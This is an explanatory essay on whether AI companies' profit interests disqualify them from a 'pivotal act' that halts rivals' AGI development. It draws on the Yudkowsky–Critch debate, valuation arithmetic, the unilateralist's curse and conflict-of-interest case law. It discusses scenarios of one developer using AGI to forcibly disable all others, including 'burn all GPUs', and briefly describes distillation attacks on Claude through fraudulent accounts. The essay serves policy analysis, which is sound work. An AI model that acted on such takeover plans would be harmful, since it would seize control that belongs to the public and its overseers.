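# Whether a profit interest disqualifies AI companies from acting for all humanity

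## Halting rivals' AI development, and who would profit

AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence models. Several of them aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can. Some researchers who expect such systems to be dangerous have concluded that the first developer to build a safe one should use it to stop everyone else from building an unsafe one. On this view, the developer would be acting for all humanity.

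An AI company that halted its rivals' work would also be removing its competitors. It could expect to become far more valuable, and so could the shares held by its founders, investors and staff. Critics call this a profit interest and argue that it disqualifies the company from deciding on humanity's behalf. A profit interest is money that a company, its owners or its staff stand to gain from one outcome of a decision rather than another. To judge the critics' argument, it helps to know what the proposed act is and roughly how much money is at stake.

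### What a pivotal act is

Such a step is usually called a pivotal act. The term comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and wrote much of Arbital, a website of explanatory articles. Arbital's *Pivotal act* reserves the term for "actions that will make a large positive difference a billion years later". The entry calls this a guarded term, meaning that readers should not stretch its definition, because people who want their own project to count will otherwise find a roundabout argument that it does.

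The bar for calling an event pivotal is high. Curing cancer doesn't meet it, because the danger from AI would remain the same. The entry also lists making a billion dollars on the stock market among the things that don't count. It compares AI development to dealing from a deck in which the aces are superintelligences, AIs far beyond human ability. A red ace is a good outcome and a black one is fatal. An event that changed the aces from 10% red to 90% red would be pivotal, while one that raised the chance of a red ace from 50% to 51% would be very welcome but not pivotal.

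Stopping rivals is only one candidate for a pivotal act. Arbital also lists raising human intelligence well above its present limits and copying human researchers into computers that run them at high speed. Until late 2021, "pivotal" covered catastrophes as well as rescues, but researchers then limited it to rescues. In arguments about AI companies, the relevant sense is even narrower: a single deliberate act that stops others from building dangerous AI.

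Delaying AI development by a few years is not enough by itself to count as a "pivotal act", although people often use the term that way. Raemon (2022), in *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific*, recalled hearing the term discussed only from 2020 and suspected that most people had picked it up from context without reading the definition. One commenter on the post said that a six-year delay would suffice only if somebody also had a plan to complete the remaining work in that time, whereas the acts Yudkowsky had proposed would let the delay last as long as necessary. The length of the delay affects profit because the company behind such a halt would face no new competition throughout.

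*AGI Ruin* (Yudkowsky, 2022), a long list of reasons to expect disaster, argues that an act of this kind is necessary. The chips that run AI are everywhere and researchers keep publishing better algorithms, so about two years after the leading developer gains the ability to destroy the world, five others will have it too. If all the big developers hold back together, they only delay the day a smaller one gains that ability. Building a weak, harmless AI doesn't help, because it won't stop somebody else from building a stronger one six months later. Yudkowsky concludes that while only one or a few developers have AGI, they must use it to do something big enough to stop the rest.

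Yudkowsky adds that nothing weak enough to be safe for that reason alone could prevent all other AGI. The stock example of an act that could is "burn all GPUs" (the chips in question). Yudkowsky says this is not a proposal, but a mild overestimate of the power the real act would require.

### Critch's objection and the replies

Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, had already attacked the idea in April 2022, two months before *AGI Ruin* appeared. Critch (2022), in *"Pivotal Act" Intentions*, reported hearing the same argument from dozens of people, at least a dozen of whom meant it seriously. It runs as follows:

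1. AGI could cause human extinction unless its builders align it very carefully with human values.
2. If the first group to build AGI makes a safe one but allows other projects to continue, one of those will probably build an unsafe one.
3. Therefore the first group should use its AGI to disable the others.

Critch accepts the first step, and accepts the second if "the group allows" is changed to "the world allows". Most of the disagreement is about that change. Critch argues that a company with AGI does not have to use it against its rivals. Well before it has AGI, the company will probably have developed other surprising capabilities, which it can demonstrate to neutral and influential outsiders who had doubted they were possible. Those outsiders can then help regulate everyone, so no single company has to do all the work or make all the judgments.

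Critch also argues that planning to shut down other AI projects by force does damage years before anyone acts on the plan. Critch's definition of force includes bloodless methods that violate other people's property or the norms of public communication. A company with such a plan has to hire people who accept it. Those people will find it hard to work in good faith with neighbouring institutions, which will start to avoid them. As the team grows and staff come and go, the feeling of "us against the world" weakens, and colleagues begin to suspect each other of disloyalty to the plan. If the team ever has a powerful technology, it will feel pressure to use it before a competitor can respond. Meanwhile, competitors hear about the plan from departing employees, fear for their property and perhaps their safety, and race harder to develop AI.

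A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Credible plans for a "pivotal act" may drive AI race dynamics*, models the last of these worries as a game in which two equally capable developers each decide whether to race. Racing leads to catastrophe with probability *p*, in which case both get −1. If there is no catastrophe, the first to build safe AI gets *u*₁ and the other gets a lower payoff, *u*₂. If neither races, both get 0. In the simplest version, the winner immediately takes control of all other AI development, so the world faces the risk of catastrophe only once.

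Suppose a rival is racing and the race ends in disaster, with a payoff of −1, with probability *p*. Otherwise, a developer gets *u*₁ if it wins and a smaller payoff, *u*₂, if its rival wins. If the developer holds back, its expected payoff is (1 − *p*)*u*₂ − *p*. If it races too, it has an even chance of winning, and its expected payoff is (1 − *p*)(*u*₁ + *u*₂)/2 − *p*. Racing is better by (1 − *p*)(*u*₁ − *u*₂)/2, which is positive unless disaster is certain. A large profit for the winner increases the difference between *u*₁ and *u*₂, which strengthens the incentive to race.

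Critch's own objections do not involve profit and would also apply to a charity that planned the same thing. Critch thinks humanity should have some means of shutting down an AI that has escaped control, and objects only to AI developers planning the shutdown.

The second post, Critch's *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, followed in June 2022. Critch agrees with Yudkowsky that no weak pivotal act exists, and takes this as a reason not to let any single institution attempt a strong one. The world might instead reach the same safe state, a pivotal outcome, through a pivotal process in which many states and companies each carry out a part. For example, a worldwide system for detecting and shutting down rogue AI would be a pivotal act if one institution imposed it, but a pivotal process if several states and companies separately designed, built and installed the pieces. Critch expects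 a process to be harder to coordinate but safer, because it changes the world piece by piece. Critch also expects it to be easier in one respect, because it does not keep alarming everyone else.

Yudkowsky replied in the comments on the second post by asking who would run this system, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what they would do to countries that refused. He argued that a vague plan sounds less frightening than a specific one, and that "burn all GPUs" was at least openly scary. This is a fair criticism of the example, which Critch had offered as a placeholder, but it does not address the point about who should act.

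Other readers doubted that outsiders would listen. One commented under the first post that people who favour pivotal acts have not committed a fallacy, but are much more pessimistic about convincing global institutions. The commenter added that "this is the UN's job" is no use to someone who cannot get the UN to care. Another reader questioned the second step of the argument, which Critch had not challenged, saying that a safe AGI could protect people without shutting anyone down, by defending against attacks, deterring them and helping rivals to strike bargains. The same reader conceded that safety takes time, so a careful leader might lose its lead to a careless project.

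The fullest defence came from Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at MIRI, in the later comment thread. Bensinger welcomed pivotal processes as an option but objected to making pivotal acts shameful to discuss. He argued that even someone who sees only a 10% chance that humanity will need one should want people to have thought about it beforehand. He also argued that extra participants and procedures slow down the most careful project when delay would do the most harm. His opponent in the thread, who believed that many small changes can add up to safety, gave planned pivotal acts a 2–5% chance of being the solution, and Bensinger gave pivotal processes about the same. Neither showed a calculation, and their disagreement seems to rest on different intuitions about whether big problems can be solved gradually.

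Two other comments in that thread bear more closely on profit. One said that most people would oppose a world under a single power, particularly if they saw it as the rule of American technologists and "their electronic pet". The other argued that a company's attitude before it has AGI hardly matters, because a well-aligned AGI would talk it out of a bad pivotal act and into a good one. This assumes that the company cares only whether the act would lead to a good outcome. A company that stood to make a fortune from the act would have another reason to favour it, and would also decide what to ask its AGI and whether to take the advice.

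### What a company is worth

AI developers pay staff partly in equity (shares in the company or rights to receive them), so employees gain along with founders and investors when the company's value rises. Shares usually carry votes too, although at Anthropic the votes and the financial stakes are now largely held by different parties.

A company's valuation is its share price multiplied by its number of shares. The share price is whatever buyers last paid on the stock market or, if the company is private, what investors agreed to pay in the latest funding round, which can be months out of date.

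Anthropic moved from the second group to the first with its initial public offering on 19 November 2026. It offered 980 million shares at $83 each, according to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reported that the $81.3 billion raised was a record. The offer price valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company* (2026). That implies about 18 billion shares in all, so the offering covered a little over 5% of the company. Trading opened in the late morning at $111.50 a share, which valued the company at $2.01 trillion, and closed at $97.17, or roughly $1.75 trillion, a drop of about $260 billion.

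OpenAI is still private. By early November it had reportedly raised $11 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*). A month later it had extended the round, which had a $20 billion target, at the same valuation, according to the *Financial Times* (cited in Pritchard, 2026, *OpenAI Struggles to Close Its $20 Billion Round*).

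In October OpenAI had hoped to raise more, about $30 billion at a valuation above $1.4 trillion. Free Press Journal, citing Reuters, reported in *OpenAI Rushes To Close $30 Billion Funding Round Ahead Of Anthropic's IPO* that OpenAI wanted the money before Anthropic's offering in the hope of avoiding direct comparison with the figures Anthropic would disclose. Markets were unsettled that autumn, so the lower valuation may have little to do with Anthropic. But the reported hurry suggests that OpenAI expected Anthropic's accounts to affect its own valuation.

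Rivals also affect a company's value in a more basic way, by limiting its profits. Investors pay for future profits, and they discount each year's profit for how long they must wait for it and how uncertain it is. If a company earns the same profit every year forever and investors want a 10% annual return, it is worth ten times that profit. In a hypothetical market where customers spend $1 trillion a year on AI, a developer that has 40% of sales and keeps a quarter of its revenue as profit earns $100 billion a year and is worth $1 trillion. If its rivals then stop developing new models, their old ones fall behind, customers switch, and the developer can charge more because nobody undercuts it. If its share of sales rises to 80% and it keeps half of its revenue, it earns $400 billion a year and is worth $4 trillion.

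### An illustration: from $1 trillion to $4 trillion

Suppose, for illustration, that a company worth $1 trillion would be worth $4 trillion if its rivals' AI work ended. One of its founders owns 2% of it, and one of its employees has shares worth $5 million.

| | Rivals continue | Rivals stop | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole company | $1 trillion | $4 trillion | $3 trillion |
| Founder with 2% | $20 billion | $80 billion | $60 billion |
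| Employee with $5 million of shares | $5 million | $20 million | $15 million |

The starting value is below the value investors recently put on either Anthropic or OpenAI. The final value is also plausible. On the day of Anthropic's debut, Microsoft was worth $3.8 trillion and Apple $5.1 trillion, according to ABC News. A company that alone controlled AGI might be worth much more.

Some of the $3 trillion would be wealth transferred from the rivals' shareholders, whose shares would lose much of their value, and from customers, who would pay higher prices.

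The example also assumes an act that the company's own business would survive. A developer that burned all GPUs would have nothing left to run its products on, and its shares would collapse along with everyone else's. The founder's $60 billion depends on a halt that stops rivals but lets the company keep selling.

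## The argument that a profit interest disqualifies

In medicine and law, "conflict of interest" has a narrower meaning than in everyday speech, where it is often a polite term for corruption. The political theorist Dennis Thompson proposed an influential definition in 1993, and the US Institute of Medicine built on it in 2009, in the National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*. Under this definition, a conflict of interest is "a set of circumstances that creates a risk" that a secondary interest will unduly influence decisions about a primary one. The primary interest is what a professional's work is supposed to serve, such as patients' health or honest research. A secondary interest is something else the professional might gain, such as money, promotion or a favour for a friend.

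The philosopher Michael Davis holds that someone has a conflict of interest if and only if a relationship requires them to exercise judgment on another person's behalf and they have a special interest that tends to interfere with that judgment. By the first condition, a company that openly acts only for its shareholders has a profit interest but no conflict of interest until it also undertakes to decide for humanity.

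In *Commentary on "Taking a Position of Influence"*, Davis discusses an engineer who has been invited onto a committee that awards research grants and wants a grant from the same fund. The engineer might judge competing proposals too harshly, or too leniently from trying so hard to be fair. "Even you cannot know whose interest you will in fact serve," Davis writes. An AI developer is in much the same position when it decides whether its rivals' projects are too dangerous to continue.

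A person can therefore have a conflict of interest without being biased, corrupt or in bad faith. Bias means that someone's judgment is actually skewed, corruption means knowingly trading a decision for a reward, and bad faith means only pretending to serve others. The legal scholar Valsan (2016) points out that the law imposes fiduciary duties, the strict duties of people who manage others' affairs, even where nobody can question the manager's honesty.

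The National Academies give two reasons for not simply examining the decision-maker's motives or results. Outsiders can rarely discover the motives, and people qualified to judge the decision may be able to do so only after the damage has occurred. The second reason matters most when the decision is irreversible.

Conflicts also vary in severity. The National Academies assess them by how much the secondary interest is worth, how long and close the relationship is, and how much discretion the decision-maker has. They also consider what is at risk, how many people the decision affects, and who can hold the decision-maker to account. A company able to halt all its rivals would have a severe conflict by nearly all these criteria. It might gain trillions of dollars, its decision would affect everyone alive, and it might become too powerful for anyone to hold to account.

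Even a serious conflict of interest doesn't always rule someone out. The National Academies would sometimes let a scientist who holds the patent on a discovery help design an early trial of it, because the trial may not be safe without the scientist's expertise. Davis allows a conflicted engineer to go ahead if the client knows about the conflict and agrees. An AI developer might appeal to the first exception by arguing that only it can carry out the halt. The second is harder to use, because humanity has no obvious way to consent.

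### The four premises

The case for disqualification can be set out like this:

1. Anyone who imposes an irreversible change on all humanity, in humanity's name, must decide impartially.
2. A large interest in one answer prevents an impartial decision.
3. An AI developer has a large interest in ending its rivals' work.
4. No available arrangement removes that interest.

An AI developer therefore may not make the decision, even if halting rivals were a good idea and the company's leaders were honest.

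The second premise is stronger than the definition of a conflict of interest supports, because a conflict creates only a risk of biased judgment. A more careful premise would be that a large interest prevents other people from relying on the decision to be impartial. The first premise would then have to require a decision that others have good reason to trust.

Few critics have made the whole argument, but William Saunders comes close. He worked for three years on OpenAI's alignment teams and resigned after losing trust in its leadership. His *Principles for the AGI Race* offers eight principles for people who build dangerous technology. The first is to seek the broadest and most legitimate authority that circumstances allow. At a minimum, people without a conflict of interest should take part, and those with vast amounts of money or power at stake should not decide alone. Saunders adds a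 concern unrelated to money, that people who have spent years building something and making it safe cannot be trusted to think critically about its dangers.

This is weaker than disqualification, because it brings disinterested people into the room without sending the interested ones out. Some of Saunders's other principles bear on a halt more directly:

- Don't impose significant risks on others without overwhelming evidence of a net benefit, which independent people should review. Benefits 1.1 times the costs are not enough, though ten times might be.
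- Seriously try alternatives to racing, beginning with diplomacy. Saunders mentions sabotage of a reckless project as a possible last resort, but would not condone it today, or ever by anyone except a government.
- Don't give power to people or structures that nobody can hold accountable.

Under the remaining principles, developers should plan how they would leave a race, check how close it really is, weigh a rival's victory against the risks of racing, and notice when they can no longer keep to their principles. The limit on sabotage would rule out a company's pivotal act whether or not the company profited.

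Signatories of an open letter to OpenAI, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, made the same complaint about a conflict of interest more openly, in response to the company's plan to change its corporate structure. They objected that OpenAI was "sitting on both sides of the table" and "making a deal on humanity's behalf", as Al-Sibai reported in *Top AI Experts Concerned That OpenAI Has Betrayed Humankind*.

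### Three kinds of halt

The size of the profit interest depends on who has to stop. In the earlier illustration, only the company's rivals had to stop, and the company's value rose from $1 trillion to $4 trillion. The third premise is plainly true for a halt of that kind.

If the developer must stop as well, it might lose money, because investors value these companies for the profits they expect from much better models. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, with an adjusted operating margin of 11%, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the company's filing to go public. That is about $7.4 billion of operating profit a year. At the 10% return used earlier, a company that earned this much forever would be worth $74 billion, or about 5% of the $1.5 trillion at which Anthropic went public.

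Profits could still rise above that level under a universal halt, because Anthropic could stop paying to train new models while customers went on finding uses for the old ones. But even if its margin rose to 50%, revenue would have to grow about four and a half times to justify $1.5 trillion. The company has also committed to spend roughly $800 billion on computing, some of which it might no longer need. Mowshowitz reads the filing as a plan to have AI build better AI, with a warning that the business will lose to its rivals if it doesn't. A universal halt would remove that threat, but it would also remove the growth that investors have paid for.

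Under such a halt the developer still has a conflict of interest, but probably the opposite one, because it has a reason to reject a halt that humanity needs. Its suppliers probably do too. Nvidia, for example, sells the chips that AI developers use. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development in September 2026, Nvidia's head replied that developers should run as fast as they can, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026).

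In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposes a milder measure than a halt. Independent evaluators would work inside each developer, developers in democracies would agree on limits to the speed of progress, and governments would then seek a global agreement. Amodei writes that coordinated pacing would buy time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". The proposal shows how a rule for everyone can still favour the leader, because the company in front stays there if everyone slows down equally.

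Several commentators pointed to Amodei's commercial interest in a slowdown. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Amodei's company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Albergotti (2026), in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, suggested that spending billions on ever larger models was not the best sales pitch. The Chinese business commentary 锦缎 (2026), in *阿莫迪的响指* ("Amodei's finger snap"), argued that a slowdown would offer investors discipline, other developers a reason to spend less, and customers a supplier they could trust. It said that front-runners ask for a speed limit either because there is a cliff ahead or because they want to keep their lead forever, and that the cruellest guess is that both are true.

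Anthropic has an answer to part of this argument. It committed to the evaluators without waiting for its rivals, and Amodei (2026) says in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company has often given up revenue or large parts of its lead for its mission. But Amodei also calls a full pause "infeasible and undesirable", and according to Mowshowitz's reading of the filing, Anthropic will not slow down alone. This position is consistent with an honest view of what would work, but also with a wish to protect the business.

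A third option is to pause until a public body decides what happens next. Suppose the company in the earlier illustration stops its rivals for only one year. It earns an extra $300 billion that year, which is worth about $273 billion today, or one-eleventh of the gain from a permanent halt. If the company stops too, it may gain nothing. In both cases the public body decides whether the halt becomes permanent. This weakens the third premise considerably. But $273 billion is still a lot of money, and the company would have a strong reason to lobby the public body.

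### Does fear of extinction outweigh profit?

A founder who believes that a rival is about to kill everyone has a better reason to act than money. Another $60 billion would change little in the life of someone who already has $20 billion, and the founder couldn't use it if they died. Everyone shares the founder's interest in survival, so that interest doesn't conflict with the duty to humanity.

This is a good reply to anyone who thinks developers would knowingly risk the world for profit. It works less well against the charge of a conflict of interest, because the prospect of profit can affect how dangerous the rival seems to a founder and how safe the founder's own project seems. Fear would settle the matter if the danger were obvious, but in a close case the founder has to estimate the danger, and the money could influence that estimate.

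Whether a company halts everyone or only its rivals gives outsiders some evidence about its motives. Halting only rivals leaves the company's profits in place, along with the danger from its own work, which a halt for everyone would also remove. The company would then owe the world an explanation of why its own work had to continue. It might have one, such as needing further research to keep the halt in force, but people without shares in the company should be the ones to check it.

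### The campaign against Chinese rivals

US developers have already asked their government to slow some of their competitors. The dispute is partly about distillation, the training of a weaker model on the outputs of a stronger one. Developers routinely distill their own models but object when others do so without permission.

OpenAI accused the Chinese company DeepSeek of distillation in 2025. In a February 2026 memo to a US House committee, it complained of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American work, the Taipei Times (2026) reported. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published later that month, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax. By April, Google and xAI had made similar accusations, according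 to Yusuf Mahmood's written testimony to Congress.

Anthropic argued that copied models are unlikely to keep the safeguards that stop people from using AI to build biological weapons. It also said the copying attacks strengthened the case for restricting chip exports to China, because copying on a large scale takes advanced chips. In July it called for tighter controls, as Seth (2026) reported in *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*.

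The controls matter commercially because slowing Moonshot protects American developers' sales. Moonshot usually makes a major release every six months, but expects the gap to grow to a year or more if it loses all access to computing abroad, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). In a joint report that November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that American businesses are already adopting Chinese models because they are cheap, adaptable and nearly as good as the best.

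The same report supports the developers' main factual claim, concluding that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. It recommends penalties. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) also described the copying as spreading and as a threat to the effectiveness of the chip controls. So a company can have a strong interest in a claim that is largely right. Anthropic has also given up some business for its position by not selling access to Claude in China.

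None of this shows why the companies want the controls, because here both safety and profit are reasons to want them. Their motive matters less than it would for a pivotal act, because the companies only advocate the controls and the government decides. Officials can hear from chipmakers and other opponents, check the evidence and later change the rule. A developer that halted its rivals by itself would be both advocate and judge, and courts have long refused to let the same party be both.

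### The unilateralist's curse

There is reason to distrust a lone actor even if it has no profit interest. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group in which any member can take a step that affects everyone. All the members want only the common good, but each estimates the step's value independently and imperfectly. If the step is harmful, one member who is too optimistic about it is enough to make it happen, and a larger group is more likely to include such a member.

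Let *p* be the chance that one actor wrongly judges a harmful act to be good. With *N* independent actors, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ.

Suppose a pivotal act would do harm, with a true value of −10, and that each actor's estimate of that value has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 10. An impartial actor goes ahead if its estimate is above zero. To do so, it must overestimate the value by more than one standard deviation, which happens 16% of the time. Now suppose the actor would also gain 10 for itself and counts this, knowingly or not, as part of the act's value. It then goes ahead whenever its estimate of the public value is above the true value of −10, which happens half the time.

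| Independent actors | All impartial | Each adds a private gain of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 50% |
| 2 | 29% | 75% |
| 5 | 58% | 97% |

The private gain does have the advantage of making an actor less likely to pass up a good act. If the act's true value were +10, a single impartial actor would wrongly hold back 16% of the time, and one with a private gain only 2% of the time. But with five impartial actors, at least one would almost certainly carry out the act anyway, so the private gain would mainly lead to more harmful acts.

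Real developers are not independent. They read the same research and hire from the same pool of people, so they will often make the same mistakes. The figures for five actors are therefore probably too high. There may also be fewer than five actors, if only one or two companies are ever able to halt the rest.

One of the remedies Bostrom and colleagues suggest is that everyone able to act should hold a majority vote and accept the result. In the example, the chance that at least three of five impartial actors favour the harmful act is only 3%. If all five would gain from it, as five American developers might from a halt to Chinese AI, the chance is 50%, the same as for one conflicted actor alone. Voting cancels out errors that differ between voters, but not a bias they all share. Bostrom and colleagues also discuss giving a vote to everyone the act would affect, which would include people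 with no shares in any of the companies.

Much of what people now regard as progress came from dissidents whose contemporaries would have voted them down, which counts against this argument, as its proponents admit. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* takes this as a reason to welcome unilateral action. One of the paper's examples is Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, when most colleagues with access to them presumably thought it wrong. But Ellsberg risked prison and did not stand to get rich. Somebody who expects to suffer for an act needs to be more confident that it is right. In the worked example, replacing the gain with a personal loss of 10 would cut a lone actor's chance of committing the harmful act to 2%.

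## The rule that no one may judge their own cause

Lawyers often quote the rule in Latin as *nemo iudex in causa sua*, "no one may be a judge in their own cause." Orth (2023) finds it in the Corpus Juris Civilis, the emperor Justinian's sixth-century compilation of Roman law. A judge with a stake in a case must leave it to someone else, even if that judge would have been fair. The rule gives critics of AI developers a strong precedent, and several of the leading cases concern businesses that had gained power over their competitors. But courts make exceptions, including one for decisions that no impartial person can make.

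### From Bonham to Lord Cottenham

In early seventeenth-century London, the College of Physicians claimed the power to fine or imprison people who practised medicine without its licence. It did both to Thomas Bonham, who had a medical degree from Cambridge. In *Dr Bonham's Case* (1610), Chief Justice Edward Coke objected that the College's officers were at once "judges, ministers, and parties". The College apparently kept part of the fines, but the legal scholar Vermeule (2012) notes in *Contra Nemo Iudex in Sua Causa* that this money presumably went into its treasury, not to the officers who judged the cases. AI executives who own shares in their company have a more direct financial stake than those officers had.

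John Locke's *Second Treatise of Government* (1689) uses the same idea to explain why people need governments. Without one, anybody may punish a wrongdoer, and self-love makes people partial to themselves and their friends. Locke did not think an absolute monarch would solve the problem, because a ruler who answers to nobody still judges his own case. The same objection could apply to a company able to halt everyone else's AI work.

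James Madison extended the rule from judges to lawmakers in *Federalist No. 10* (1787), one of the essays defending the proposed US Constitution. He wrote that a man's interest in his own case "would certainly bias his judgment, and, not improbably, corrupt his integrity". He thought this even truer of a majority that passes laws for its own benefit. The extension matters here because a halt to AI development would govern many people's future conduct, as a law does.

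The classic case on shareholding is the House of Lords' *Dimes v. Grand Junction Canal* (1852). A canal company sued a landowner, Dimes, and won. The Lord Chancellor, Lord Cottenham, upheld the decision. Dimes did not know that Cottenham owned shares in the company worth several thousand pounds. The Lords reversed Cottenham's decree solely because of the shares. They did not investigate whether the shares had influenced him, and Lord Campbell said nobody could suppose that they had "in the remotest degree".

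In *Allinson v General Council of Medical Education and Registration*, a later English court said more bluntly that any monetary interest, "however small", disqualifies a judge, and that a court "will inquire no further". By that standard, a single share in an AI developer would disqualify its holder.

### How much money disqualifies

American courts apply a similar rule under the constitutional guarantee of due process, which requires the government to use fair procedures before taking away someone's liberty or property. In *Tumey v. Ohio* (1927), the U.S. Supreme Court reviewed a conviction by the mayor of a village of 1,104 people. Ohio let village mayors try alcohol offences from anywhere in the county without a jury. The mayor received $12 in costs for convicting Tumey and would have received nothing for acquitting him. The village also kept a share of the fines. When most of the village's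 voters signed a petition against the "Liquor Court", the mayor answered that he would keep it going if the village needed the money.

The Court held that a judge may not have a "direct, personal, substantial, pecuniary interest" in convicting someone. It also ruled out any procedure that would offer "a possible temptation to the average man" to favour one side. Some mayors would doubtless not have been swayed by $12, but the Court said that a procedure isn't fair merely because people of the highest honour could operate it justly. The sum at stake was much larger for the founder in the earlier illustration, who stood to gain $60 billion.

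The village's share of the fines was a further reason for the decision. In *Ward v. Monroeville* (1972), a similar interest was enough by itself for the U.S. Supreme Court to overturn a conviction. The mayor received none of the money, but he was responsible for the finances of the town that did. In *Dugan v. Ohio* (1928), by contrast, the Court accepted a mayor as judge because he drew the same salary whether he convicted or acquitted and had little to do with the city's finances. An AI executive who gave away all their shares would still resemble the mayor of Monroeville, because they would be responsible for a company that stood to gain.

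The U.S. Supreme Court's *Caperton v. A. T. Massey Coal Co.* (2009) considered whether gratitude could disqualify a judge. A jury had ordered Massey to pay $50 million. Before the appeal, Massey's chairman spent about $3 million helping Brent Benjamin win a seat on West Virginia's highest court, more than all of Benjamin's other supporters combined. Benjamin refused three times to step aside and joined the 3–2 majority that overturned the award.

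Judges can misread their own motives, so the Supreme Court asked, without questioning Benjamin's sincerity, whether the risk of bias was too high "under a realistic appraisal of psychological tendencies and human weakness". Five justices thought it was too high. Four dissented, including Chief Justice Roberts, who argued that the test was too vague for judges to know when they must step aside. The majority compared choosing the judge in one's own case to judging it oneself. An AI developer that picked a panel to approve its pivotal act would face the same objection.

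### Businesses with power over competitors

The case most like a company judging its rivals is *Gibson v. Berryhill* (1973). The Alabama Optometric Association had charged optometrists with unprofessional conduct for working for a company, Lee Optical. The charges went to a state board whose members all belonged to the Association and ran private practices. The corporate employees the board members wanted to bar made up half the optometrists in the state. The U.S. Supreme Court agreed with the lower court that the board members' financial interest disqualified them, but sent the case back for reconsideration in light of a new state ruling.

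The prospect of gaining their competitors' business was enough to disqualify the board members, even though nobody was going to pay them for a guilty verdict. A developer that halted its rivals would also have the prospect of gaining their business.

Courts are more tolerant when an interested body makes general rules. In *Friedman v. Rogers* (1979), the U.S. Supreme Court let Texas reserve most seats on its optometry board for members of one professional association. An optometrist outside the association had a right to an impartial hearing if the board brought charges against him, but not to a sympathetic regulator. A cap on the computing power that anyone may use to train an AI would be a general rule, but a finding that one rival's project is too dangerous to continue looks much more like the charges in Alabama.

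Even for general rules, the tolerance has a limit when the rule-maker is a competitor. A 1935 law allowed the producers of two-thirds of the country's soft coal, together with more than half the miners, to set wages and hours that the remaining mines had to follow or lose customers. In *Carter v. Carter Coal Co.* (1936), the Supreme Court struck this down as "legislative delegation in its most obnoxious form", objecting to giving anyone "the power to regulate the business of another, and especially of a competitor". The ruling is a problem for proposals to let the leading AI developers decide on a halt by majority vote, because most of them could share an interest in hampering the rest, as the large majority of coal producers did.

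North Carolina's dental board shows how a safety rule can serve the interests of a trade. Six of its eight members were practising dentists. When beauticians and others began whitening teeth for less than dentists charged, the board sent at least 47 letters telling them to stop, and they did. Most of the dentists who had complained to the board were worried about low prices, and few mentioned harm to patients. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, brought a case, and the board replied that state bodies are exempt from that law.

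The Supreme Court held in *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015) that a board controlled by active competitors is exempt from antitrust law only when the state actively supervises it. The supervisor must review the substance of the board's decisions, be able to veto or change them, and not be a competitor itself. These requirements are useful for anyone designing a halt that AI companies help to run. A company that halted others for safety reasons should also expect outsiders to check its internal messages for discussion of prices.

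The longest dispute of this kind concerns Amtrak, the US passenger railway, which runs mostly on tracks owned by freight railroads. A 2008 law required Amtrak and the Federal Railroad Administration to write performance standards together. If the two could not agree, either could ask for an arbitrator, whose decision would bind both. A freight railroad that delayed passenger trains could be investigated and have to pay Amtrak penalties.

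A federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, first ruled that Congress could not give such regulatory power to a private company. The U.S. Supreme Court set that decision aside in *Dep't of Transp. v. Ass'n of Am. Railroads* (2015) because Amtrak counted as part of the government for this purpose. The D.C. Circuit still struck down the law in *Association of American Railroads v. United States Department of Transportation* (2016), holding that Amtrak had a financial interest and so could not regulate railroads that competed with it for track. The court said entities created by Congress could "either compete, as market participants, or regulate, as official bodies".

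The government had pointed to Amtrak's public duties, such as reduced fares for elderly and disabled people. The D.C. Circuit answered that many companies must obey laws that serve the public, and that this doesn't stop them from seeking profit. The same reasoning applies to Anthropic and OpenAI, which are public benefit corporations, for-profit companies whose directors must balance shareholders' returns with a stated public benefit.

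In *Association of American Railroads v. United States Department of Transportation* (2018), the D.C. Circuit majority removed only the arbitration clause. Amtrak could still propose and argue for standards, because none would take effect unless the neutral agency agreed. One judge dissented, reading the 2016 ruling as barring Amtrak from the process altogether. The majority relied on older cases, including one from 1940 in which coal producers proposed minimum prices but a government commission could reject or change them. An AI developer could likewise draft a halt and lobby for it, if an agency with no stake could reject it.

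None of these rulings would directly bind a developer acting alone. Due process restrains governments and the private bodies to which they delegate power, so a company that destroyed its rivals' chips would face the ordinary law on property damage, computer crime and monopoly. But the coal producers and Amtrak lost even though Congress had given them their powers, and a developer that nobody had authorised would have a weaker claim than they did.

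### When nobody is impartial

When every available judge has the same interest in a case, the rule of necessity allows them to hear it, because otherwise no one could (Bayer, 2007, *The Rule of Necessity*). In *United States v. Will* (1980), federal judges sued because Congress had cancelled their pay rises. Any federal judge who heard the case would be deciding their own salary, so the Supreme Court decided it under this rule. The judges won for two of the four years in dispute.

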